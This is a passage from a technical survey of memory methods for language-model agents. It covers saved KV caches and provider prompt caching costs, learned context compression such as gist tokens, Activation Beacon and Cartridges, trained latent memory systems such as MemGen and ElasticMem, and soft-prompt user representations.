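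Reading every saved session soon becomes slow. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attention state for 300 sessions of 2,000 tokens each, or about 20 days of use, takes up 79 gigabytes. Loading it at 5 gigabytes per second would take about 16 seconds. If the model then wrote 64 tokens for each session in turn, at 30 tokens per second, the writing would take over 10 minutes. Running all 300 sessions in parallel at full speed would cut the writing time to about 2 seconds but would need much more hardware. For a full year of sessions, loading alone would take nearly 5 minutes.

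The proposal therefore includes an optional search that selects promising sessions before the system loads any caches. This makes a longer history practical but brings back the risk of missing the session that contains the evidence.

Kfir and Kfir have not measured KV-LTM's answer quality, and they calculated its storage and timing figures from assumed amounts of use. They also have not tested their assumption that a model with fewer than 70 billion parameters can read the sessions well enough. Researchers could test this without a working cache store by having the model read each session as text and scoring its answers, since a restored cache should match a fresh prefill.

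### The caching that providers sell

Providers already sell a short-lived form of cache reuse. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a guide for developers, describes a cache that lasts five minutes by default or an hour for a higher price, with each use restarting that period. Anthropic holds the cache in memory and deletes it soon after it expires.

The system computes a hash of everything up to a marked point in the prompt and looks for the same hash among recent requests. The prompt begins with the definitions of the agent's tools, followed by the system instructions and then the conversation. Changing a tool's definition therefore invalidates the whole cache, while changing a message invalidates the cache only from that message onward. If a developer includes the current time before the marked point, the hash differs on every request and the cache is never reused. For the same reason, when an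 agent edits notes stored near the start of the prompt, it loses the cache for everything after them.

For Claude Fable 5.2, ordinary input costs $8 per million tokens. Writing to the cache costs $10 for the five-minute version and $16 for the one-hour version, and reading from it costs $0.20. Repeated text read from the cache is therefore 97.5 percent cheaper than ordinary input, compared with 90 percent for most of the older Claude models on Anthropic's price list.

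The low price of reading from these caches makes them very useful within a session, but they are poorly suited to carrying memory from Monday to Thursday. Keeping 132,000 tokens in the one-hour cache for those three days would take about 72 requests to renew it before it expires, which would cost roughly $1.90 in total. Processing the same tokens from scratch on Thursday would cost about $1.06.

Google has charged directly for storage time. In August 2024, the programmer Simon Willison reported a storage price of $4.50 per million tokens per hour for Gemini 1.5 Pro. At that rate, storing the same 132,000 tokens for three days would have cost about $43.

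### Why a model update makes a saved cache useless

After an update, a model's new weights produce queries that no longer properly match the saved keys. This is a more abrupt version of the problem Wu and colleagues saw during training. Fine-tuning has the same effect, so an agent that also learns by changing its weights would have to rebuild its saved caches after each change. A new tokenizer or a change to the fixed instructions that precede each session also invalidates the caches.

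KV-LTM keeps the text as its primary record, so it can rebuild the cache for a new model. But the new model would have to prefill the user's whole history, which at 30,000 tokens a day comes to about 11 million tokens a year. Alternatively, the old model could keep reading the saved sessions while a newer one combines its answers. The old model would still select the evidence from each session, though, so the assistant would get only part of the benefit of the upgrade.

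## The case for compressing text into learned tokens

A saved KV cache has an entry for every token. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that work with vectors instead of words, argues that most tokens only keep a text grammatical and coherent. Each token must also be one item from a fixed list, whereas a vector of several thousand numbers can represent a mixture of many words. Supporters of compression conclude that a model can learn to store a passage's meaning in far fewer vectors than the passage has tokens.

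*In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) supports this argument and also shows its limit. The researchers trained a model to compress 512 tokens into 128 vectors and then write the text out again. For normal text, the copy scored 99.3 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. The score fell to 3.5 when they turned the text into nonsense by replacing every token with the next one in the model's vocabulary, and to 0.2 for completely random tokens. The 128 vectors had the same capacity each time, so the model must have relied on patterns it already knew. A commit hash has no such patterns, which is why exact strings are the hardest thing for these methods to keep.

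### Monday's session at a ratio of 16

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, define the compression ratio as

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{L}{t}$$

where $L$ is the number of original tokens and $t$ is the number of compressed tokens that replace them. If Monday's session is 2,000 tokens long, a ratio of 16 leaves 125 compressed tokens. On Thursday, the model attends to those 125 instead of the original 2,000. The median coding request of 132,000 tokens would shrink to 8,250.

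In Llama 3.1 8B, the full key-value cache for the 2,000 tokens takes up 262 megabytes, while the cache for 125 compressed tokens takes up about 16. Compression therefore saves space in the context window and in the processor's memory, but not on disk, where the text itself takes up only about 9 kilobytes.

Deng and colleagues sort the designs by two choices. The first is what to store for each compressed token. A system can keep the token's hidden state, the single vector that leaves the last layer, and feed it back into the model where a word embedding would go, or it can keep the token's keys and values from every layer. Hidden states take less space (about 1 megabyte for all 125 tokens in this example), but the model has to process them again. The second choice is where to place the compressed tokens. Each token placed at the end of a segment can draw on the whole segment, while each one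 spread among the words mainly has to cover the few tokens just before it.

### Early designs that keep hidden states

The main designs date from 2022 to 2024, and researchers tested them on models that are now old. *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev, 2022) splits a long text into segments and passes a few memory vectors from each segment to the next. The model reads each segment with a copy of these vectors at each end. The copy at the start gives the segment's tokens access to information from earlier segments. The copy at the end attends to the whole segment, and its hidden states become the memory for the next segment.

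Bulatov and colleagues trained the model with standard next-token prediction. They let the gradient flow back through up to four earlier segments, so the model learned to store what would help it later. On Wikipedia articles, a model without memory had a perplexity of 29.95, and adding ten memory vectors lowered this to 25.04. Transformer-XL, an older design, reached 24.68 by keeping hidden states for 75 tokens at each of its 16 layers. The paper claims similar quality with up to ten times less memory. The compression ratio rises as the text gets longer, because the number of memory vectors stays the same.

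AutoCompressors remove that restriction by keeping the vectors from every segment. Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts*, added 50 special tokens to the end of each segment. The hidden states at those positions are the segment's summary vectors, and the model receives all earlier summary vectors as a soft prompt before it reads the next segment. The training loss is

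$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\ln P\left(w_{i,t} \mid \sigma_{<i},\, w_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $w_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of segment $i$, $w_{i,<t}$ are the tokens before it in that segment, $\sigma_{<i}$ are the summary vectors from all earlier segments, and $N$ is the total number of tokens. The loss falls when the summary vectors help the model predict later text. Chevalier and colleagues varied the segment lengths during training so that the model could compress passages of different sizes.

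Replacing 2,048 tokens with 50 vectors gives a compression ratio of about 40. When Llama-2 7B received 6,144 tokens of earlier text as 150 summary vectors, its perplexity on the next passage fell from 5.40 to 5.07. With plain text, perplexity was 5.06 using only the last 512 tokens and 4.76 using all 6,144. So each summary vector replaced 41 tokens but helped prediction only about as much as three or four of them. That is still better than one token per vector, but a high compression ratio doesn't mean that the model kept most of the information.

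Ge and colleagues trained their in-context autoencoder to reproduce the text itself. A LoRA adapter turns the model into an encoder. The encoder reads a passage of up to 512 tokens followed by 128 memory tokens, and the hidden states of those memory tokens become the compressed version. The original model, with its weights frozen, then reads the compressed version in place of the passage. Training begins with two losses:

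$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AE}} = -\log P(c \mid \tilde m_1,\ldots,\tilde m_k), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\log P(o \mid \tilde m_1,\ldots,\tilde m_k)$$

The $\tilde m$ terms are the $k$ compressed vectors, $c$ is the passage and $o$ is the text that follows it. The first loss rewards reconstructing the passage, and the second rewards continuing it, which discourages the encoder from learning only to copy. Ge and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder on 240,000 examples of a passage, a request about it and a good response. Training updates only the adapter and the memory-token embeddings, which together have about 1 percent as many parameters as the model.

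Llama-2 7B's answers got worse at the headline compression ratio of 4. GPT-4 compared the answers from 128 compressed vectors with those from the original text. It preferred the compressed version in 20 percent of cases and the original in 45 percent, and rated the rest as ties. With 256 vectors, a ratio of 2, it preferred each version in 22 percent of cases.

### Early designs that keep keys and values

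Gist tokens require almost no change to ordinary training. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) put one or more gist tokens between an instruction, such as a request to translate into French, and the text it applies to. They also changed the attention mask, which determines which tokens can attend to which. The gist tokens can attend to the instruction, but later tokens can attend to the gist tokens and not to the instruction. The model can therefore follow the instruction only if the gist tokens' keys and values carry it.

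The training loss is the usual one for teaching a model to follow instructions, $-\log p(y \mid G(t), x)$, where $y$ is the correct output, $x$ is the text to work on and $G(t)$ is the gist of instruction $t$. After training, the model can compress a new instruction in a single pass. The software caches the gist and discards the instruction.

Mu and colleagues report compression of up to 26 times and found that a single gist token worked about as well as ten. On instructions that people had written for the test, ChatGPT judged LLaMA-7B's answers from one gist token better than those of an uncompressed model 45.8 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. But these instructions averaged about 26 tokens, and fitting a sentence or two into one token's keys and values is much easier than fitting in a record of an agent's day of work. The time saved was also small, at most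 4.2 percent.

*Long Context Compression with Activation Beacon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to long documents. The method divides a text into chunks of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and inserts beacon tokens at regular intervals. At a ratio of 16, one beacon follows every 16 tokens, so Monday's session would get 125 beacons. As the model reads a chunk, each beacon gathers information through attention. The system then discards the ordinary tokens' keys and values, keeps those of the beacons, and moves to the next chunk. New text only adds beacons, which suits an agent whose history keeps growing.

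The loss has the same form as for AutoCompressors, with the beacons' keys and values in place of summary vectors. Training keeps the original weights frozen and changes only the beacon embedding and a separate set of query, key and value matrices for beacons. Zhang and colleagues picked a compression ratio of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 at random for each chunk, so one model can work at any of these ratios.

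At a compression ratio of 4, Qwen-2 7B scored 40.5 on questions about single documents, compared with 41.0 for an uncompressed model fine-tuned on the same data. At a ratio of 8 and a context of 128,000 tokens, the cache was an eighth of its normal size and the model answered about twice as fast. When Zhang and colleagues moved all the beacons from among the words to the end of each chunk, the score at a ratio of 4 fell from 40.5 to 35.2.

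Deng and colleagues compared the arrangements directly by giving each the same training on Llama 3.1 8B. These are average scores over seven kinds of long-context task:

| What the system keeps | Position of compressed tokens | Examples | Ratio 4 | Ratio 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | End of segment | Recurrent Memory Transformer, AutoCompressors | 29.3 | 27.6 |
| Keys and values | End of segment | Gist tokens | 30.9 | 29.4 |
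| Keys and values | Among the words | Activation Beacon | 46.2 | 34.9 |
| Everything (no compression) | – | – | 55.6 | 55.6 |

The table omits hidden states placed among the words because that combination would require too many separate passes through the model. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. At a ratio of 16, the best arrangement scored 40.4 on questions about long documents, close to the uncompressed model's 41.6. Its average is much lower because it did badly on tasks that require exact recall or careful ranking.

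### Training a cache for one body of text

The designs above train a compressor once and then use it on any text. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small KV cache, called a cartridge, for one body of text, such as a codebase or a patient's records. It does this by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights frozen, which takes far more computation for each text. A server can load a cartridge like any other saved cache.

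Their first attempt trained the cache to predict the text itself. It memorized a long financial document almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than a full cache. But the model could do little except recite the document. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore developed a method they call self-study:

1. The software takes a piece of the text, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, and puts it in the model's context window.
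2. A general instruction tells the model to start a conversation about the piece, for example by asking a question or requesting a summary. A second copy of the model, which also has the piece in its context window, replies.
3. The model processes the conversation again with only the cartridge in place of the piece. Training adjusts the cartridge to bring the model's predictions closer to those it makes with the text.

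The last step minimizes

$$\sum_{(x,\tilde c)}\sum_{i} D_{\text{KL}}\left(\mathcal{F}(\cdot \mid \tilde c, x_{<i}) \,\Vert\, \mathcal{F}_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $\tilde c$ is the piece of text, $x$ is the conversation about it and $Z$ is the cartridge. $\mathcal{F}$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and $\mathcal{F}_Z$ gives them when the cartridge is loaded. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Matching all the probabilities teaches the cartridge more than matching only the words of the reply. The starting point matters too. On LongHealth, a set of questions about patient records, a cache that began as random numbers reached 29.9 percent accuracy. One that began as the real cache of the text's first tokens reached 55.3 percent.

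Across their benchmarks, Eyuboglu and colleagues report that cartridges matched the quality of having the full text in the context window while using 38.6 times less memory. A server could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second when serving many users with different texts. The memory saving at equal quality ranged from about 10 times on LongHealth to as much as 100 times on questions about research papers. Quality falls gradually as cartridges get smaller. In a blog post on the project, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and Arora (2025) report LongHealth scores of 55.1 percent for a 0.96-gigabyte cartridge and 47.7 percent for a 52-megabyte one.

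A cartridge can also cover more text than fits in the context window, because self-study processes the text in pieces. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cartridge for Llama 3.1 8B on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with very few speakers. The model translated better with the cartridge than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its context window.

Training a cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors, while an ordinary prefill takes seconds. The extra time could be worthwhile for a codebase that a team asks about hundreds of times a day, especially if the training runs at night. It makes little sense for a single 2,000-token session that an agent may never need again.

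### Faster caches and collections of caches

*Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce similar caches without gradient descent. The method first collects a sample of the queries that the model produces when it repeats or discusses the text. It keeps the keys that matter most to those queries, then calculates new values for these keys so that attention gives nearly the same results as before.

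They also have to correct for the smaller number of keys. Attention divides its shares among all the keys in the context window, so a passage that shrinks from 2,000 keys to 125 would lose influence to whatever text comes next. Zweiger and colleagues add a bias $\beta_j$ to each remaining key $C_j$ so that, for a query $q$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{\,qK_j^{\top}} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{t} e^{\,qC_j^{\top}+\beta_j}$$

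where the $K_j$ are the $T$ original keys and $t$ is the number that remain. If a query scores 0 against every key, the left side is 2,000 and the right side without biases is 125. A bias of $\ln 16$, or about 2.77, on every key makes them equal. In practice, each key gets its own bias, which reflects how many of the original keys it stands for.

Attention Matching answered questions about long stories more accurately than Cartridges at a compression ratio of 50 and was about 100 times faster, although longer training might have improved the cartridges. Baseten (2026), a company that hosts AI models, notes that the most effective sample queries still take minutes to generate for each text. Its own method, STILL, returns to the older approach of training one compressor for all texts. The compressor is a separate module that compresses the cache at every layer.

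An agent with months of history would need many cartridges, and these can interfere with one another. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of cartridges for company reports and found that the model could answer questions about both companies. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) tried this with 20 patient records. The model answered 73.6 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly with only the right patient's cartridge loaded, but 26.0 percent with all 20 loaded, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing.

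Hardalov and colleagues fixed this by training the cartridges together. In a quarter of the training examples, the model had the relevant cartridge and a random selection of others, which trained the cartridges to stay distinct. Accuracy with all 20 loaded rose to 77.8 percent, though the model still scored higher, at 87.4 percent, with the full text of the right record. An agent that added a cartridge after each session would probably need to train it alongside older ones. It could instead search for the few cartridges relevant to a question. In the team's tests, searching for cartridges matched or beat searching for passages of text and used a quarter to a third as many prompt tokens.

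Cartridges can also disrupt answers to questions unrelated to the stored text. With an ordinary cache, the model can mostly ignore an irrelevant document because the document's keys match the new queries poorly. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) note in *Cartridges++* that self-study trains a cartridge only on questions about its own document. In their tests, cartridges disrupted unrelated answers more than the full document did, and the model sometimes attributed an invented quotation to the document. Eyuboglu and colleagues saw almost no such harm, but they checked for it with only one general-knowledge test.

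Laguna and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which worked on four benchmarks while keeping the cartridge's benefits. One adds a small share of general questions to the training data and trains the cartridge to leave the model's normal answers unchanged. The other uses a router, a small classifier that removes the cartridge when it classifies a question as unrelated. A router is a poor fit for memories such as the user's dislike of a date library, because it could easily classify that memory as irrelevant to a request that mentions neither dates nor libraries.

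### Use in agents

Zweiger and colleagues note that deployed agents still mostly summarize or drop old context instead of compressing it this way. One practical obstacle is that using compressed tokens requires access to the model's embeddings or cache, and developers who send text to a commercial model through an API normally have neither.

In *On Problems of Implicit Context Compression for Software Engineering Agents*, Gelvan, Slinko and colleagues (2026) at JetBrains and the Technical University of Munich tested compressed tokens in a coding agent. They applied the in-context autoencoder to Qwen3-8B at a compression ratio of 4. The agent compressed any command output or file longer than 256 tokens and kept its instructions, its own actions and shorter outputs as text. On single questions about a paragraph, the model using compressed tokens gave exactly the right answer 67 percent of the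 time, compared with 54 percent for the unmodified model and 70 percent for one fine-tuned without compression.

The agent did much worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It solved 7 with compression, while the unmodified model solved 19 and the fine-tuned one 86. However, compression let it take 40 percent more steps before it ran out of context. Gelvan and colleagues suggest that small errors in file paths accumulate over many steps. They also suggest that training contributed, because it rewarded each compressed output only for helping with the next action and so did not teach the encoder to keep details that would matter ten steps later.

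This is direct evidence against using the 2023 design in a coding agent, but weaker evidence about newer designs. Qwen3-8B is a small model that solved less than 4 percent of the problems even with the full text. The autoencoder also keeps hidden states at the end of each passage, which was the weakest arrangement in Deng and colleagues' comparison.

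## The case for latent memory trained for agents

The compressor in the JetBrains coding agent learned only from the agent's next action. Several research groups instead train an agent's memory on whether the agent completes the whole task. They argue that much of what an agent learns is a skill, a habit or a half-formed plan, which is hard to put into words. For example, an agent might learn over many sessions when to stop patching a failing build and reread the error log. The agent can keep a note not to persist too long, but the right moment depends on many small cues that nobody would think to write down.

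Vectors are also easier to train than notes. A model that writes a note picks each word from a fixed list, and a gradient can't pass through that choice. If a network produces vectors instead, the gradient can run from the agent's later actions back through the vectors into that network, so training can adjust the memory directly according to how well the task went.

*M+* (Wang, Krotov and colleagues, 2025) adds that text stores information redundantly and that conflicting notes are hard to reconcile. For agents that handle images, *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a caption may omit spatial detail that nobody expected to need.

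### A fixed pool of vectors

One approach builds the memory into the model. *MEMORYLLM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gave each of the 32 layers of Llama-2 7B a pool of 7,680 memory vectors, or about a billion numbers across all layers. Every token the model reads or writes can attend to the whole pool in each layer.

To store a passage, each layer processes it together with the newest 256 vectors in its pool. The layer's last 256 output vectors carry the new information. The system deletes 256 vectors from the pool at random and adds the new ones, so the pool never grows. Storing a passage takes an ordinary pass through the model, with no gradient descent.

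Each update deletes one vector in 30. If $N$ is the size of the pool and $K$ is the number of vectors replaced, the expected share of a passage's vectors that survive $t$ later updates is

$$\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^{t}=\left(\frac{29}{30}\right)^{t}$$

About 71 percent remain after 10 updates, 51 percent after 20, 36 percent after 30 and 3 percent after 100. A smaller $K$ slows forgetting but leaves less room for each passage. When Wang and colleagues halved $K$ to 128, accuracy on one set of questions fell from 46 to 34 percent immediately after the model read the answer.

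If each update covers 512 tokens, Monday's 2,000-token session would take four updates and leave about 1,000 vectors in each layer. Reading another 132,000 tokens, the size of the median coding request, would take 258 more updates, after which less than one of the 1,000 vectors would survive on average. Because deletion is random, the commit hash would be as likely to be lost as a greeting.

Wang and colleagues also tried blending old vectors with new ones instead of deleting old ones at random, but this damaged both, and the model could no longer fully recover even the latest passage. Random deletion leaves the surviving vectors intact. After 650,000 updates, the model still answered questions about the newest passage as well as before.

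Its recall of older passages fell faster than the formula predicts, although some knowledge remained after 20 updates. A likely reason for the faster decline is that an answer can depend on several vectors. The chance that two particular vectors both survive 20 updates is only about 26 percent.

### A store for what the pool drops

M+ keeps the vectors that MemoryLLM would delete. It moves them from the graphics processor to a store in the computer's main memory. The store holds up to 150,000 vectors per layer, and M+ discards the oldest when it is full. When the model answers a question, each layer retrieves 2,560 stored vectors and uses them alongside the 10,240 in its pool.

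A trained retriever chooses them. Two small networks shrink the question's hidden states and the stored vectors to about 200 numbers each, and the dot product of the results measures how well they match. Training minimizes

$$-\log p_+ - \log(1-p_-)$$

where $p_+$ is the score for vectors from earlier parts of the same document and $p_-$ is the score for unrelated vectors.

Wang and colleagues report that M+ extends retention from under 20,000 tokens to over 160,000. The long-term store accounts for only part of this gain, because M+ also uses Llama 3.1 8B, a larger pool and more training on long documents. A version with those changes but no long-term store retained information for up to 50,000 tokens. After 160,000 tokens, the retriever found about 30 percent of the vectors that held the answer, compared with 3 percent for random selection.

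M+ stores exactly as many numbers as a full KV cache would for the same text. It replaces 512 tokens with 256 vectors per layer, but each vector has 4,096 numbers, while a token's key and value in Llama 3.1 8B have 2,048 between them. The benefit is that most of the vectors can stay off the graphics processor.

Plain text still did better when it fit in the context window. On a set of long-document tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.81 with a 16,000-token window, while M+ averaged 32.78. The largest gaps were on questions that combine several passages. M+ beat three Llama setups on questions about whole books, but that comparison did not include the 8B model with its full 128,000-token window.

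*Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) applies the same long-term store to a version of MemoryLLM that receives an instruction with each document. It retrieves all the vectors from a relevant document together, which avoids splitting up related information.

### Generating memory in the middle of a task

The systems above retrieve or keep vectors made when the model first read a passage. *MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025) instead generates new vectors when the agent needs them. It freezes the main model and adds two LoRA adapters, a trigger and a weaver. At each comma or period, the trigger uses the model's hidden states to compute the probability that memory would help. If the system calls for memory, generation pauses while the weaver turns the same hidden states into a few vectors (2, 4 or 8 in the main tests). The model attends to these as it continues.

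The weaver learns from past tasks, either by imitating good examples or through group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt $i$ receives an advantage based on its reward $R_i$:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions from the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. It also penalizes the trigger for calling on memory too often.

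MemGen therefore stores experience in the weaver's weights. The vectors are temporary, and adding a new lesson requires more training. This makes MemGen a hybrid of latent memory and learning in weights, although the main model stays unchanged. After training on several subjects in turn, it scored 40.3 percent on an earlier mathematics test, compared with 28.6 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

Some evidence suggests that the vectors carry skills. Zhang and colleagues sorted them into clusters and removed one cluster at a time. Removing one caused more planning errors, while removing another caused more mistakes with tools and answer formats. The clusters' effects overlapped, and converting the vectors into words produced unreadable text.

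Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlashMem*, speed up this process by reusing the model's KV cache. A small added layer starts from the model's last hidden state, attends to the existing cache and produces new memory vectors. In place of a trained trigger, FlashMem measures how widely the model spreads its attention:

$$\mathcal{H}=-\sum_j a_j\ln a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the share of attention on token $j$. This entropy is 0 if all attention falls on one token and about 4.6 if it is spread evenly over 100. High entropy often accompanies confusion, so FlashMem generates memory when the average across attention heads passes a threshold. It leaves out the first few tokens, which attract attention whatever they contain.

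With 64,000 tokens of input, FlashMem took 12.3 milliseconds per step, compared with 62.0 for MemGen and 10.0 for the unmodified model. FlashMem and MemGen had similar scores. On Qwen3-4B, FlashMem solved 61.1 percent of problems in the coding test KodCode, compared with 59.8 percent for MemGen and 56.5 percent for the unmodified model. FlashMem doesn't shorten the input, and its vectors come from the current session's cache, so it would need the cache or text of an earlier session to help with what happened in it.

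### Composing memory from a record

*LatentMem* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for teams of agents with different roles. The system stores past tasks as raw text and turns them into vectors only when an agent needs them. It finds the most similar past task, and a trained network called a composer converts that record into eight vectors for each agent, which depend on the agent's role. An agent that writes code and one that reviews it therefore receive different memories of the same task. GRPO-style training updates the composer but not the agents' weights.

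The system adds new experience to the record without further training. When Fu and colleagues stopped these additions, the score on a planning test fell by 7.6 points. Giving every agent the same memory lowered a coding score by 2.3 points in a simple team and 6.5 points in a more complex one.

*ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) varies how much memory each past passage receives. A frozen model encodes every passage in advance and keeps its last 20 hidden states. For a new question, the agent retrieves several passages, and a small network assigns each one between 0 and 20 vectors. GRPO trains this network on whether the final answer or action was right, so the network can assign no vectors to a passage that resembles the question but doesn't help.

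In one household task, the agent had to heat an apple and put it on a countertop. ElasticMem gave a large share to the plan for a cooling task that ended at an open shelf, and less to heating tasks that ended at a coffee machine. Supporters of latent memory have this kind of transferable plan in mind. However, Feng and colleagues caution that such examples don't prove that a particular memory caused a success.

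### Vectors that turn back into text

*NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed instead to preserve facts. Its autoencoder turns a passage of up to 128 tokens into 15 vectors and can decode them back into text, which might also help people check a latent memory. In training, a model first learns to repeat a passage. Vectors then replace the passage one block at a time, and a frozen decoder has to reproduce the missing words.

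The reconstruction is good but not exact, scoring 90.6 out of 100 on BLEU for text from the LoCoMo conversations. The vectors worked poorly as a direct substitute for text. Qwen3-8B answered 29 percent of LoCoMo questions correctly from the vectors, 54 percent from the decoded text and 70 percent from the original text. Decoding also loses the token saving, because the text returns to the context window. Vectors that are good for reproducing a passage are evidently not the best for reasoning about it, which supports the argument for training on the task itself.

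### How strong the text baselines were

These are the main results, each next to the best text-memory result from the same comparison. ALFWorld is a set of simulated household tasks that an agent performs through text commands.

| System | Base model | Test | Best text memory | Latent memory | Vectors the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGen | Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld | 80.3% | 90.6% | 2, 4 or 8 at a time |
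| LatentMem | Qwen3-4B | Average of six tests | 56.1 | 62.8 | 8 per agent |
| FlashMem | Qwen3-4B | KodCode | – | 61.1% | 8 at a time in the speed test |
| NextMem | Qwen3-8B | LoCoMo | 70% (original text) | 29% | 15 per passage |
| ElasticMem | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 42% | 53% | 0 to 20 per passage |
| ElasticMem | Qwen2.5-7B | Four sets of memory questions | 43% | 83% | 0 to 20 per passage |

Latent memory can use far fewer tokens than text memory. On the memory questions, ElasticMem used 443 tokens on average, compared with 7,926 for MemoryOS, the most accurate text memory. On ALFWorld, ElasticMem used about 9,000 tokens per task, compared with 26,700 for Mem0, the best text memory there. Fu and colleagues report that LatentMem used half as many tokens as common memory designs and took about two-thirds of the time.

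The accuracy comparisons are less clear, because the latent systems were trained on the tasks and the text memories mostly were not. In the MemGen experiments, an agent trained with GRPO but given no memory completed 85.6 percent of ALFWorld tasks, more than the best text memory did. MemGen beat text memory by ten points but this agent by only five. Similarly, LatentMem beat the best text memory by 5.4 points on KodCode but fine-tuned agents by only 2.6. On trivia questions, however, it beat fine-tuned agents by 11.7 points.

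In the most useful control, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to use retrieved text, giving it the same source material and training examples as ElasticMem. On LoCoMo, the best untrained text memory scored 42 percent, the best trained text version 68 percent and ElasticMem 84 percent, so training accounts for roughly 60 percent of the gap between untrained text and ElasticMem. On ALFWorld, the corresponding scores were 42, 45 and 53 percent. ElasticMem's lead over trained text is evidence for latent memory, but it combines the effects of the vectors, the retrieval method and the variable budget. The memory questions also came with answer choices, so the scores don't show that the model could reproduce a stored detail unaided.

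ElasticMem's main ALFWorld comparison has another weakness. Its vectors encoded skill descriptions that Google's Gemini, a stronger model, had written, while the text-memory methods had to produce their own notes from raw task records. Gemini had therefore already put the skills into sentences, which weakens the claim that sentences can't capture skills, although vectors may still be a better way to deliver them to a small model.

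The text memories were also not the strongest available. Most of the ones in the ElasticMem comparison summarize or reorganize a conversation before storing it, but keeping the conversation word for word worked better in An's results. None of the main comparisons includes a text memory written by a model that had learned from task rewards which notes to write.

### Small models and repeated tests

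All these results come from open models. Most have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and FlashMem's largest has 32 billion. Small models write poor notes and often fail to use good ones, so text memory may look worse in these tests than it would with a leading model.

The ALFWorld results fit this explanation. MemGen beat the best text memory by 23 points on a 3-billion-parameter model and by 10 points on an 8-billion-parameter model. ElasticMem's lead fell from 30 points on its 3-billion-parameter model to 11 on its 7-billion-parameter model, but it grew from 34 points to 40 on questions about past conversations. Two model sizes are too few to predict what would happen with Claude or GPT, and outside researchers lack the access to test this.

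Other teams have rerun MemGen on small models, with mixed results. Hou and colleagues found that it improved on the unmodified model in mathematics and coding. Feng and colleagues retrained it on Qwen2.5-7B and found that it completed 36 percent of ALFWorld tasks, while Mem0, a text memory, completed 42 percent. In the original paper, MemGen beat every text memory. Feng's team used a different base model and different text memories from the original paper, and both teams that reran MemGen had a rival system to promote. Still, the reversal suggests that MemGen's advantage on household tasks depends heavily on the setup.

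## The case for a learned representation of each user

The systems above mostly learn how to do tasks. Other researchers use vectors and small adapters to represent an agent's user. They argue that taste and style show up in thousands of small choices that no written profile lists. The user from Monday's session can tell the agent to avoid a date library, and a written note is enough to record that. But the same user may also like short functions, plain variable names and comments only where the code is surprising. Few people could list all their habits like these, though their past work contains examples of them.

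Training on everyone's feedback together tends to average out differences in what users prefer. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A model that learns a single score from both users' feedback rates the two styles almost equally and satisfies neither user.

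### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a short series of trained vectors placed before the input, where words would otherwise stand. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced a simple way to train one. Each vector is as long as a word embedding but doesn't have to match any word. Gradient descent changes only these vectors and leaves the model's weights frozen. The loss is

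$$-\log P_{\theta,\theta_P}(Y \mid [P;X])$$

where $P$ is the soft prompt, $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the correct output, $\theta$ is the frozen weights and $\theta_P$ is the numbers in the prompt.

The largest model Lester and colleagues tested was Google's T5 with 11 billion weights. For that model, a prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers, or about 41 kilobytes at 2 bytes each. With 100 vectors, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning of the model on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, but it did less well on smaller models. The researchers mostly could not interpret the trained vectors.

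They trained one prompt for each task. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) extends the method to people by multiplying each vector of a shared prompt by a number that belongs to the user:

$$P_u=[z_{u,1}p_1;\, z_{u,2}p_2;\, \ldots;\, z_{u,m}p_m]$$

If the shared prompt has 20 vectors, the system stores only 20 numbers for each person.

### Turning a history into embeddings

A trained encoder can also compute a user's vectors from the user's history, with no training for that user. *User-LLM* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with records of films watched and products or places reviewed. The encoder is a small transformer that first learns to predict the next event in many people's histories. It produces one embedding per event, and another module can compress these embeddings. Layers of the language model then attend to them, with queries from the text and keys and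 values from the user's history.

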